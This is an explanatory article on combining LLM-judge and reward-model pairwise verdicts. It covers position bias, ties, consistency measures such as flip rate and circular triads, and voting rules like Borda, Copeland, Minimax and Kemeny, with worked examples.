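# Aggregating pairwise comparisons from LLM judges and reward models with voting rules

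## What LLM judges and reward models do, and where voting rules come in

An LLM judge is a large language model that developers prompt or train to rate an answer or pick the best of several, usually answers written by other language models. Human raters can do the same work, but their time is expensive, and companies now rely on LLM judges to build and test language models. A judge shown the same two answers twice sometimes picks a different one the second time. One remedy is to ask many times and combine the verdicts. Scholars have studied how to combine many opinions into one decision since the eighteenth century, mostly for elections and juries.

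### Judges and reward models

The simplest LLM judge is an ordinary chat model prompted to evaluate answers. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints an influential prompt written for the chat test MT-Bench. It gives the model a user's question and two answers, and tells it to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The model must write a short explanation, then name the better answer or declare a tie. The prompt also tells the model not to let the order of the answers influence its decision, but this instruction often fails to prevent position bias, which is a tendency to favour the answer shown first, or the one shown second, regardless of quality.

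A scalar reward model does a similar job without writing anything. Developers take a language model and add a layer that turns its internal representation of a question $x$ and an answer $y$ into one number, $r(x,y)$. They then train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The usual training objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model in which the chance that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

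$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the model to assign high probabilities to the answers people preferred. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own.

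A generative reward model writes its verdict as text. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, which reads a question and two answers and produces a single label, A or B. Newer versions first write an analysis of both answers, which a developer can inspect. Scalar models give only a number, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which calls these models "discriminative", lists the number's opacity among their weaknesses. A generative reward model that compares two answers does the same thing as an LLM judge, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the two names as synonyms.

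### Where the verdicts go

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study on training judges, points out that such verdicts enter at every stage of a model's development. When the model is in use, a system can generate several answers to one question and return the one the judge picks, which is called best-of-N selection. During training, the verdicts serve as rewards for the model's answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In testing, a judge compares different models' answers to hundreds of questions, and the results rank the models.

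The second use is now routine at large developers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a generative reward model to compare every pair of answers that the model in training gave to the same prompt. Later that year, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used less compute by comparing each answer with one fixed answer from another model, Gemma 4 31B-it.

An inconsistent judge does less harm in some of these uses than in others. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran GPT-4.1 twice as the judge of the same two models' answers to 500 prompts from the test Arena-Hard v2.0. The temperature was zero, which should remove most randomness from the output. The overall score moved by about one point between runs, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. This inconsistency is tolerable when deciding which of the two models is better, because errors in opposite directions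 cancel over 500 prompts, but not when each verdict is used to choose an answer or give a reward.

### One answer, two answers, or a whole list

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes three ways to present answers to a judge. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer and grades it, for example from 0 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers and picks one. In listwise ranking, it sees the whole set and orders or scores the answers together. Pointwise scoring cannot have position bias because the judge sees only one answer at a time. Pairwise comparison gives the judge a specific alternative to compare each answer with, which may be why it has become so common.

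*Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) points out that comparing answers two at a time does not give the judge an overall view of the answers. If answer A beats B and answer C beats D, those results don't show whether A or C is the best of the four. Comparing every pair among $n$ answers takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders to offset position bias. Eight answers then need 56 calls. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a shortcut that compares one randomly chosen answer with each of the others in both orders, which takes only 14 calls for eight answers.

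Even a complete set of comparisons gives only wins and losses, but a training algorithm needs a numerical reward for each answer. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to one prompt and gives each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A scalar reward model supplies the rewards directly. With a pairwise judge, they have to be constructed from the comparisons, and the method used affects the training results. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same data and found the generative one much better at picking the preferable of two answers. Most of that lead disappeared in reinforcement learning, where they used the probability of the model's verdict as the reward. They attribute the loss to this conversion of verdicts into rewards, and propose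 building rewards from the ranking of the answers instead.

### How reinforcement learning trains a judge

Developers first improved LLM judges by rewording their prompts, then by training them on examples of good judgements, and more recently by using reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces this sequence. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls reinforcement learning on the final verdict the dominant approach, but proposes an alternative.

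Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that says which answer is better. The judge writes some reasoning and ends with a verdict, which earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. The judge does this several times for the same example, and the algorithm then makes judgements with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose that six of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.75, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus this average, divided by the standard deviation, which is about 0.58 for a correct attempt and −1.73 for a wrong one. If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, the example doesn't change the judge. The reward depends only on the verdict, so the reasoning changes only to the extent that some ways of reasoning lead to correct verdicts more often.

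The labels don't have to come from people. Whitehouse and colleagues used 22,000 artificial pairs. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was one that missed the known solution. For 17,000 requests from real users, which had no solution to check against, they had a model distort the request and used its answer to the distorted version as the worse one. They also showed the judge each pair in both orders, and in one version of the reward, the judge was rewarded only if it was right both times. For its judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA also swapped the answers in its training data, and rewarded accurate helpfulness scores for the two answers as well as an accurate ranking.

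The model before this training is the base judge, and the model after it is the RL-trained judge. In most work on judges, "base" refers to an instruction-tuned model, which already follows requests and holds a conversation. Whitehouse and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and *S2J* (2025) gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as its "base model". In work on mathematical reasoning, "base" often means a pretrained model that has learned to continue text but has not been instruction-tuned, as in *General-Reasoner* (2025). The difference can distort a before-and-after comparison. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), pretrained models struggled at first to put their answers in the required format, so part of what they gain from reinforcement learning is the ability to answer in a usable form. An instruction-tuned base judge already has most of that ability, so a gain measured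 against it better reflects improvement in judging.

### What voting theory contributes

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' opinions into one decision. In the standard setting, each voter ranks a set of candidates, and a rule turns the rankings into a winner or a single common ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the subject to the eighteenth-century Frenchmen Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda and the twentieth-century economist Kenneth Arrow. The voters don't have to be people. With an LLM judge, the candidates are answers or whole models, and each call to the judge supplies a vote. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses no judge and treats each test question as a voter, whose ranking of the models is based on how often they solve that question.

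Condorcet discovered that majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. If a third of a group ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the last third ranks them C, A, B, then two thirds of the group prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This preference cycle leaves the group without a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other answer in a majority vote between the two. Taking the majority verdict on each pair is therefore not always enough to produce a ranking. Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and the other voting rules offer different ways to produce one, and their rankings can differ.

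An LLM judge can produce a cycle more easily than Condorcet's group. Each of his voters had a consistent ranking, but a pairwise judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A in separate calls, with no memory of its earlier decisions. If it picks the better answer 70% of the time, independently on each pair, a single round of votes on three answers will form a cycle 21% of the time.

### Differing values or noisy measurements

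*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) describes two views of voting. In the first, voters want different things and there is no correct outcome, so the purpose of the vote is to find an acceptable compromise. In the second, some candidates really are better than others, and the purpose is to infer which ones from votes that are imperfect measurements of their quality.

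Condorcet held the second view. *Rationalizations of Voting Rules* (Elkind and Slinko, 2016) connects it with medieval church elections, in which people believed that God already knew the best candidate and that the vote would reveal that choice. The two views lead to different tests of a rule. If voters differ in their values, we can ask whether the rule treats them fairly and meets other general requirements, though Arrow proved that some reasonable-looking requirements cannot all hold together. If votes are measurements, we can ask how often the rule gets the right result. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015), for example, calculates how many votes various rules need to recover a true ranking.

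Both views have a place in work on language models. When people label the training data for a reward model, their disagreements may well be about values. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) criticises the standard method for treating every conflict between labels as error around a shared truth. But repeated calls to one judge use the same model, question and two answers each time, and a minority verdict doesn't represent a group of people with different values. When Yorke reran her judge, a fifth of the outcomes changed without any change in anyone's values. The measurement view fits this case much better, especially where the question has a checkable answer.

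Treating disagreement between verdicts as error works less well for questions of taste. Hong and colleagues observe that the verdict on such questions depends heavily on which criteria the judge happens to apply, so two calls may differ because one rewarded brevity and the other completeness. Calling either verdict an error assumes that the label determines which criterion counts.

Under the measurement view, the benefit of combining votes can also be calculated. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters make independent errors and each is right with the same probability, above one half, their majority is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each vote is right 70% of the time, the majority of three votes is right 78% of the time and the majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. If the probability is below one half,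 combining votes lowers accuracy. With eleven votes that are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 25% of the time.

The assumption that judges err independently is doubtful. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested it on panels of different models and found that they tend to fail on the same items. A panel of seven judges, each from a different model family, carried about as much information as two independent votes. Repeated calls to a single model are even less independent because they share the same training and blind spots. Repeating a call can average out random variation in a judge's answers, but it will not correct an error that the judge makes every time.

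How much aggregation can achieve therefore depends on the voting rule and on how much of a judge's error varies from one vote to the next. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) showed that, contrary to what Condorcet thought, the answer that beats every other by a majority is not always the one most likely to be best, and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate. The first question is how the various rules combine votes, and when the choice between them matters. The second is whether aggregation improves a judge less after reinforcement learning than before it. It may, because Hong and colleagues note that this kind of training is known to make a model's output less varied, and averaging helps little when votes hardly vary. The third is whether this loss of variety explains any difference in the gains.

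## Collecting the comparisons and checking their consistency

To collect votes for a voting rule, a developer has to choose which pairs to compare, in which order to show the two answers, how often to repeat each call, how much randomness to allow, and whether the judge may declare a tie. These choices determine how much the judging costs and which of the judge's errors can cancel out. A few simple checks then show how badly the votes contradict each other, even if nobody knows the right answers.

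### Which pairs to compare

The most thorough design is a round robin, in which every answer meets every other. The cheapest is a knockout, in which the loser of each match drops out and the winners meet again until one remains. For eight answers, the number of calls to the judge is:

| Design | One order | Both orders | Both orders, five votes in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 28 | 56 | 280 |
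| Knockout | 7 | 14 | 70 |

The gap widens with more answers, and with sixteen, a round robin compares 120 pairs while a knockout has only 15 matches. Even the round robin is affordable for a one-off evaluation. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, estimate that 19,500 judgements from an inexpensive commercial model cost less than $7. Cost matters more in reinforcement learning, where every training step produces new answers to compare. Repeating comparisons also uses calls that could cover more pairs. With eight answers, a knockout with five votes in each order takes 70 calls, while a round robin with one vote in each order covers every pair in 56.

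The draw affects who wins a knockout, and the format also hides inconsistency. No three answers are all compared with each other, so the results cannot contain a cycle, however erratic the judge is. The same is true when each answer is compared only with one fixed reference answer. To check a judge's consistency, a developer needs a round robin on at least some prompts.

Tests that rank whole models also often compare every model with one fixed baseline model. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined this practice with 20 models, using prompts from the AlpacaEval test and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They used each model in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all twenty rankings. A round robin scored with the Bradley-Terry model agreed more closely than the fixed-baseline method with Chatbot Arena, a ranking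 based on human votes. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is 100% for identical rankings, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, and the Kendall correlation, a stricter measure, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%.

A round robin requires many comparisons when the list of models is long, because each new model has to be compared with all the others. Xu and colleagues propose a scheme that needs fewer comparisons. Borrowed from Swiss-system chess tournaments, it compares a new model mostly with the models closest to its current estimated strength. In a set of twenty models, a new model needs about five opponents, and the resulting rankings agree with human votes almost as well as those from a full round robin.

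### In which order to show them

Showing each pair in a random order stops position bias from favouring particular answers on average, but each vote is still biased. Judging each pair in both orders largely cancels the bias within that pair.

A developer who already plans to collect several votes on each pair can use both orders without collecting more votes. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, a Google study presented at ICML 2026, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each pair of translations twelve times. They coded a verdict as 1 for one translation, −1 for the other and 0 for a tie, and measured the average distance from the human raters' verdict, so lower is better. For English to German, the error fell from 0.58 with all twelve votes in the same order to 0.55 with six votes in each order. For Chinese to English,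 it fell only from about 0.534 to 0.527.

Sometimes the winner changes with the order, so that A wins when it comes first and B wins when B comes first. The usual practice, which *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes as its baseline, is to record a tie. Another option is to give each answer half a win. The totals are the same if the voting rule scores a tie as half a win, but some rules discard ties. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* lists several rules in two versions, one that ignores ties and one that counts them as half. A rule that ignores ties leaves the comparison out, while recording half wins keeps it as evidence that the two answers are close.

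Both practices discard information about how confident the judge was. If the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other, the two verdicts disagree, but the average probability is 65% in A's favour. Developers with access to these probabilities can average them. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that using the mean of a judge's distribution consistently outperforms using its most likely verdict.

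### How often to repeat a call, and at what temperature

Repeated calls in the same order may agree almost every time. Feng and colleagues had a judge compare each of 800 pairs 20 times, and its verdicts matched the most common verdict for that pair at least 97% of the time, so two such calls would disagree on at most 6% of pairs. But when they swapped the order of the answers on 1,120 pairs, the most consistent of three judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs, and the least consistent on 76%. With judges like these, a second call is much more useful with the order reversed than as a repeat.

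Some set-ups are far less repeatable. When Yorke reran GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, 21.2% of outcomes changed. The judges and prompts differed, so neither figure reliably predicts how repeatable a new judge will be. Rerunning a few dozen of the new judge's calls in the same order gives a direct estimate of its repeatability.

Raising the temperature makes a judge's written reasoning more varied, which could make additional votes more informative. Dadkhahi and colleagues tested their own method of combining votes at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. With twelve votes on an instruction-following test, the error was 0.442 at a temperature of 0.1, 0.421 at 0.5 and 0.428 at 0.9. On most of their other tasks, the error was also slightly higher at very low temperatures and showed no clear trend above 0.5. They suggest that samples at low temperatures converge on one line of reasoning, so twelve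 votes provide little more information than one. On most tasks, the benefit of extra votes levelled off at about twelve.

Temperature has almost no effect on position bias, measured as how often the order of the answers changes the verdict. Feng and colleagues tested two Qwen judges across the same temperature range, and the smaller one's rate on difficult comparisons stayed between 37.8% and 37.9%.

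### Whether to allow ties

A judge that must pick a winner between two equally good answers may choose by position. Dadkhahi and colleagues tested this on 336 pairs of translations that human raters had called equal, and showed LLM judges each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times, an excess of 14.6% of all votes. With ties allowed, the excess fell to 3.1% of all votes, or 5% of the votes that still picked a winner. For Qwen3-Next-80B, an 8% lean towards the second translation almost disappeared, although only 32 of its 672 votes were ties.

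Xu and colleagues instead found that a tie option made the judge less consistent. They had GPT-4-Turbo reason about answers from three closely matched models. Without a tie option, it preferred the same answer in both orders for all three pairs on 301 of 805 prompts. With one, it did so on 210. The two studies disagree partly because they used different measures. Dadkhahi and colleagues measured the net advantage of the first position, in which opposite errors cancel, while Xu and colleagues counted every reversal. A tie option may remove a judge's overall bias towards one position and still make its judgments of individual pairs less consistent.

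Ties also create contradictions. A judge may call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but still prefer A to C. *TrustJudge* attributes most of the inconsistencies it found to ties. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, pooling probabilities instead of recording disagreements as ties reduced the share of small answer sets with a contradiction from 15.22% to 4.40%. Some of that drop is automatic, because a method that declares fewer ties has fewer chances to produce contradictions involving them. Such contradictions also aren't always errors. If A is slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, a sensible judge might notice only the larger difference between A and C.

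The number of ties also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Dadkhahi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash three versions of the same instructions, and its tie rate ranged from 12.4% to 37.6%. If a voting rule treats those ties as genuine, a small edit to the prompt can change the results.

### Learning when a split vote means a tie

Dadkhahi and colleagues propose using a few labelled examples to learn how to interpret a judge's votes. Their method uses the full vote count, whereas a simple majority treats a 5–4 split like a 9–0 split. It uses Davidson's 1970 version of the Bradley-Terry model, which allows ties.

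Suppose that $n$ votes on one pair include $c_A$ for answer A, $c_B$ for answer B and $c_0$ ties. The method computes two numbers:

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{c_A + 1}{c_B + 1}, \qquad t = \log\frac{c_0 + 1}{n + 1}$$

The first, $s$, measures A's lead among the votes that picked a winner. The second, $t$, is negative and rises towards zero as ties become more common. Adding 1 to each count avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The probabilities of the three possible labels are then

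$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta s}}{Z}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{e^{-\beta s}}{Z}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{\gamma t}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the three numerators. Without ties, this would be the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula with a strength difference of $2\beta s$. The labelled examples determine the three parameters: $\beta$ sets how much a lead counts, $\nu$ how common ties are in general, and $\gamma$ how much weight the judge's own ties receive. Between 60 and 80 labelled pairs were enough for stable results.

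Finally, the method picks the verdict with the lowest expected error, where mistaking a win for a loss counts twice as much as mistaking it for a tie. It therefore chooses A if the probability that A is better exceeds one half, chooses B if the probability that B is better does, and otherwise declares a tie.

The same votes can therefore lead to different verdicts on different tasks. If seven of twelve votes are for A, three are for B and two are ties, the verdict under the average parameters fitted to Chinese–English translation is A, with a probability of 59%. Under those fitted to mathematics questions, the verdict is a tie, with a probability of 96%. On mathematics, even an 11–1 split gives a tie, and only a unanimous vote gives a win.

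The method had the lowest error on all eight benchmarks. With twelve votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, its error on mathematics was 0.285 and its accuracy was 72%, compared with 0.384 and 64% for a majority vote. On Chinese–English translation, the error fell less, from 0.527 to 0.497. There, the calibrated judge agreed with the majority of the other human raters more often than seven of the eight individual raters did.

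The size of these gains depends heavily on how the benchmarks define a tie. Six of the eight come from RewardBench 2, which sorts answers into accepted and rejected. Dadkhahi and colleagues labelled any pair of two accepted or two rejected answers a tie, so between half and 72% of the pairs are ties. A majority vote does not take this rule into account. On the factuality task, it declared a tie for only about 6% of pairs, when 53% were labelled as ties, and its error with twelve votes was 0.647. Always declaring a tie would have given an error of 0.467, compared with 0.451 for the calibrated method. On mathematics, always declaring a tie would give 0.502, so the votes contribute much more there. The fitted parameters also transferred poorly between the translation tasks and RewardBench 2, so a new kind of task needs new labels.

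The method has a more basic limitation for choosing the best of several answers. Because $\beta$ is positive, A has a higher probability than B exactly when A has more votes, so a system that has to pick one of the two will pick the same one as a simple vote count. Calibration is still useful when a tie is an acceptable result, because it changes how large a lead must be to count, or when a later step can use the probabilities.

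### Measuring inconsistency without labels

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the two orders give incompatible verdicts. Feng and colleagues call it intra-pair instability (IPI) and use it in SAGE, a set of tests for judges that needs no human labels. They write $y_{ij} = 1$ if the judge prefers answer $i$ when it comes first and $j$ second, $-1$ if it prefers $j$, and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge gives opposite numbers in the two orders, and for $n$ answers

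$$\text{IPI} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A win in one order and a tie in the other also counts as a flip. Random variation can cause flips too, so comparing the flip rate with the disagreement between repeated calls in the same order shows how much of it is due to position. A judge without position bias would be inconsistent on at most two thirds of pairs on average, which is the rate it would reach by choosing at random between A, B and a tie. The 76% that Feng and colleagues measured for Llama3-8B therefore implies position bias.

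Flips concern one pair at a time, so to detect contradictions across pairs, a developer can measure the share of prompts with at least one preference cycle. This share depends strongly on the number of answers per prompt. A judge that picks each winner at random produces a cycle on 25% of prompts with three answers and on more than 99.9% of prompts with eight.

The statisticians Kendall and Smith published a measure in 1940 that takes the number of answers into account. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply it to LLM judges. It counts circular triads, which are sets of three answers whose results form a cycle. Every set of three that is not circular contains exactly one answer that beats the other two. An answer with $s_i$ wins plays that role in $s_i(s_i-1)/2$ sets, so subtracting these from the total number of sets leaves the circular ones:

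$$T = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{s_i(s_i-1)}{2}$$

The largest possible count, $T_{\max}$, is $n(n^2-1)/24$ for an odd number of answers and $n(n^2-4)/24$ for an even number. The coefficient of consistency, $\zeta = 1 - T/T_{\max}$, is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible.

Suppose a judge compares five answers, and its verdicts follow the order A, B, C, D, E with one exception: E beats A. The answers have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, respectively. Five answers form ten sets of three, and the sum in the formula is 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7, which leaves 10 − 7 = 3 circular triads: A, B, E; A, C, E; and A, D, E. The maximum for five answers is five, so $\zeta = 1 - 3/5 = 0.4$.

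That is a low score for a judge with a single inconsistent verdict. A judge choosing at random would average 0.5 on five answers, 0.3 on eight and 0.09 on thirty, so for small sets the coefficient means little until a developer averages it over many prompts. The coefficient also depends on where an error falls. If the judge had instead wrongly preferred C to B, the verdicts would fit the order A, C, B, D, E, with no cycle, and the coefficient would be 1.

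Feng and colleagues add a measure called total-order violation (TOV), the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. They count the two presentation orders of each pair separately, so six answers give 30 verdicts. A pair whose verdict flips with the order can't fit any ranking, so it adds at least 1 to the TOV. Position bias alone can therefore produce a high TOV, even without cycles.

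### How inconsistent judges are

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on trios of models, showing each pair in both orders, with two calls per order at temperature zero. They treated an average preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and counted both cycles and contradictions involving ties as inconsistencies. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts, regardless of how closely the models were matched.

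Position bias accounts for much of this inconsistency. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer contradictions than choosing an order at random. When the models being compared were closely matched, its preferences were the same in both orders for all three pairs on 217 of the 805 prompts, and only one of its 68 contradictions occurred on those prompts. Averaging did not help with GPT-3.5-Turbo, where position influenced the verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. Averaging two opposite verdicts gave many pairs a preference close to 50%, which created more ties and slightly more contradictions.

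Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before its verdict made it less sensitive to order but raised the number of contradictions from 68 to 153. Feng and colleagues asked the judge to write a rubric once for each question and apply it to every pair, which cut IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. This supports their view that judges change criteria from one pair to the next.

SAGE tested thirteen judges on 650 questions, each with six answers. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. This setup is closer to best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, where one model writes all the answers. The table shows results for five of the judges and a group of human raters.

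| Judge | Flip rate, easy | Flip rate, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 12.6% | 38.8% | 1.92 | 6.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 2.50 | 7.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| Human raters | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.24 | 6.52 |

Every judge became much less consistent on the hard version. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the thirteen, changed its verdict on a quarter of its pairs when the order was swapped. General ability did not reliably predict consistency, since an open model with only four billion parameters was more consistent than GPT-5-Chat. The human figures are not quite comparable with the models' because each model judged both orders of a pair, while different people saw each order. The human figures therefore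 include disagreement between people.

Counting violations of a total order adds less information beyond the flip rate than it seems to. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate of 25% on 15 pairs means 3.75 flipped pairs per question, which account for at least that many of its 4.08 violations. Position bias and random variation within pairs are therefore enough to explain nearly all of its inconsistency on this measure. This fits what Xu and colleagues found and suggests that the first priority is to collect votes in both orders.

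Pokharel and colleagues measured consistency on decisions with higher stakes. They asked three models with seven or eight billion parameters which of two households seeking homeless services was more vulnerable, and which of two emergency patients a hospital should see first. Each of the four datasets had between 325 and 698 cases, and the models compared 40% of the possible pairs. The coefficient of consistency ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, so roughly 2% to 5% of triads were circular.

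In a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced strengths, that share should shrink as the number of cases grows, because most pairs are then far apart and easy to judge, and cycles occur almost only among close neighbours. In these datasets the share stayed about the same, which suggests that the judges also made errors on pairs that were not close. A rule that relies on the Bradley-Terry model would assume a pattern of noise that these judges did not have.

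Pokharel and colleagues also ran the procedure twice and compared the two rankings to measure stability. Qwen's rankings were the most stable on all four datasets, while Llama always had the fewest circular triads. The contrast is clearest for families seeking housing, where Llama's coefficient was 0.87 and Qwen's 0.79, but the Kendall correlation between runs was 0.88 for Llama and 0.93 for Qwen. For emergency patients, the three models' stability scores were within 0.003 of each other, so their order means little. They recommend starting with a complete round robin on a small sample, such as 30 cases. If it shows many cycles, more votes of the same kind won't remove them. If it shows few cycles but the final ranking still changes between runs, the judge needs to compare more pairs.

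### Coherence and accuracy

If the answers have a true order, verdicts that contradict each other can't all be right. If at least four verdicts would have to change before the set fits any ranking, at least four are wrong. Less consistent judges also tend to be less accurate. Across the thirteen judges, Feng and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.88 between total-order violations and error rates on questions with known answers.

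Consistency does not show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle. Xu and colleagues' results contain a likely example. When they stopped treating near-even preferences as ties, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave contradictory preferences on no more than 2% of prompts, about as rarely as GPT-4-Turbo, although it could hardly tell good answers from bad. They suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided the outcome once showing each pair in both orders had cancelled its position bias. In their ranking of models, correcting for length raised the round robin's correlation with human votes from 85.4% to 96.4%. Replacing the fixed baseline with a round robin raised the correlation by only 4 points without the length correction and 1.4 points with it.

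## Turning comparisons into a ranking

Suppose a judge compares four answers, A, B, C and D, voting ten times on each pair, five times in each order. The table shows how many votes each answer wins against each opponent.

| | against A | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 4 | – | 9 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 1 | – | 6 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 | – |

A beats B 6–4, B beats C 9–1, and C beats A 7–3, so the majorities form a cycle. All three beat D. There is no Condorcet winner, and the common rules deal with the cycle in different ways:

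| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Borda (win count) | B, A, C, D |
| Bradley-Terry | B, A, C, D |
| Copeland | A, B and C tied, then D |
| Minimax | B, A, D, C |
| Kemeny | B, C, A, D |
| Ranked pairs | B, C, A, D |
| Schulze | B, C, A, D |
| Knockout | A, B or C wins, depending on the draw |

In the formulas below, $N_{ij}$ is the number of votes for answer $i$ over answer $j$, and $M_{ij} = N_{ij} - N_{ji}$ is the margin of $i$ over $j$. For example, B's margin over C is 9 − 1 = 8.

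### Counting wins and defeats

Under Borda's rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. A candidate's total is therefore its number of pairwise wins, which a developer can also count when the judge has only compared pairs and its verdicts fit no ranking:

$$\text{Borda}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} N_{ij}$$

B has 4 + 9 + 7 = 20 wins, A has 6 + 3 + 8 = 17, C has 7 + 1 + 6 = 14, and D has 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. B comes first even though A beat it, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Each answer took part in 30 votes, so the win rates are 67%, 57%, 47% and 30%.

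Copeland's rule looks only at who won each pair. An answer's score is the number of opponents it beats minus the number it loses to:

$$\text{Copeland}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \text{sign}(M_{ij})$$

A, B and C each beat two opponents and lose to one, so each scores 1, and D scores −3. The rule counts B's 9–1 win over C the same as A's 6–4 win over B, so it can't separate the top three.

How much information is lost by ignoring margins depends on the judge. If every pair came out 10–0, an answer's win count would be ten times the number of opponents it beat, so Borda and Copeland would always give the same ranking. Judges that almost always repeat their verdicts, like those of Feng and colleagues, come close to this when they see a pair in only one order. Margins are more informative when the votes vary, and when they vary more on close pairs than on easy ones.

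Minimax scores each answer by its worst defeat, and the smallest worst defeat wins:

$$\text{Minimax}_i = -\max_{j \neq i}\, \max(0, M_{ji})$$

B's only defeat is by 2 votes and A's is by 4, while D's worst defeat is by 6 and C's is by 8. Minimax therefore ranks them B, A, D, C, which puts D above C even though D lost to all the others, including C. Minimax is a reasonable way to choose a winner, but its lower places can be misleading because each depends on a single result.

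### Finding the order that fits best

Kemeny's rule considers every possible order of the answers and chooses the one that agrees with the most votes. The score of an order is

$$K = \sum_{i \text{ above } j} N_{ij}$$

Four answers have 24 possible orders. D loses to every other answer, so swapping it with the answer just below it always increases the score, and the best order must have D last. That accounts for 8 + 7 + 6 = 21 votes. Six orders of the other three remain:

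| Order | Votes respected among A, B and C | Total with D last |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 + 3 + 9 = 18 | 39 |
| A, C, B | 3 + 6 + 1 = 10 | 31 |
| B, A, C | 4 + 9 + 3 = 16 | 37 |
| B, C, A | 9 + 4 + 7 = 20 | 41 |
| C, A, B | 7 + 1 + 6 = 14 | 35 |
| C, B, A | 1 + 7 + 4 = 12 | 33 |

The Kemeny order is B, C, A, D, which matches 41 of the 60 votes. At least 19 votes would have to change for all 60 to fit one ranking.

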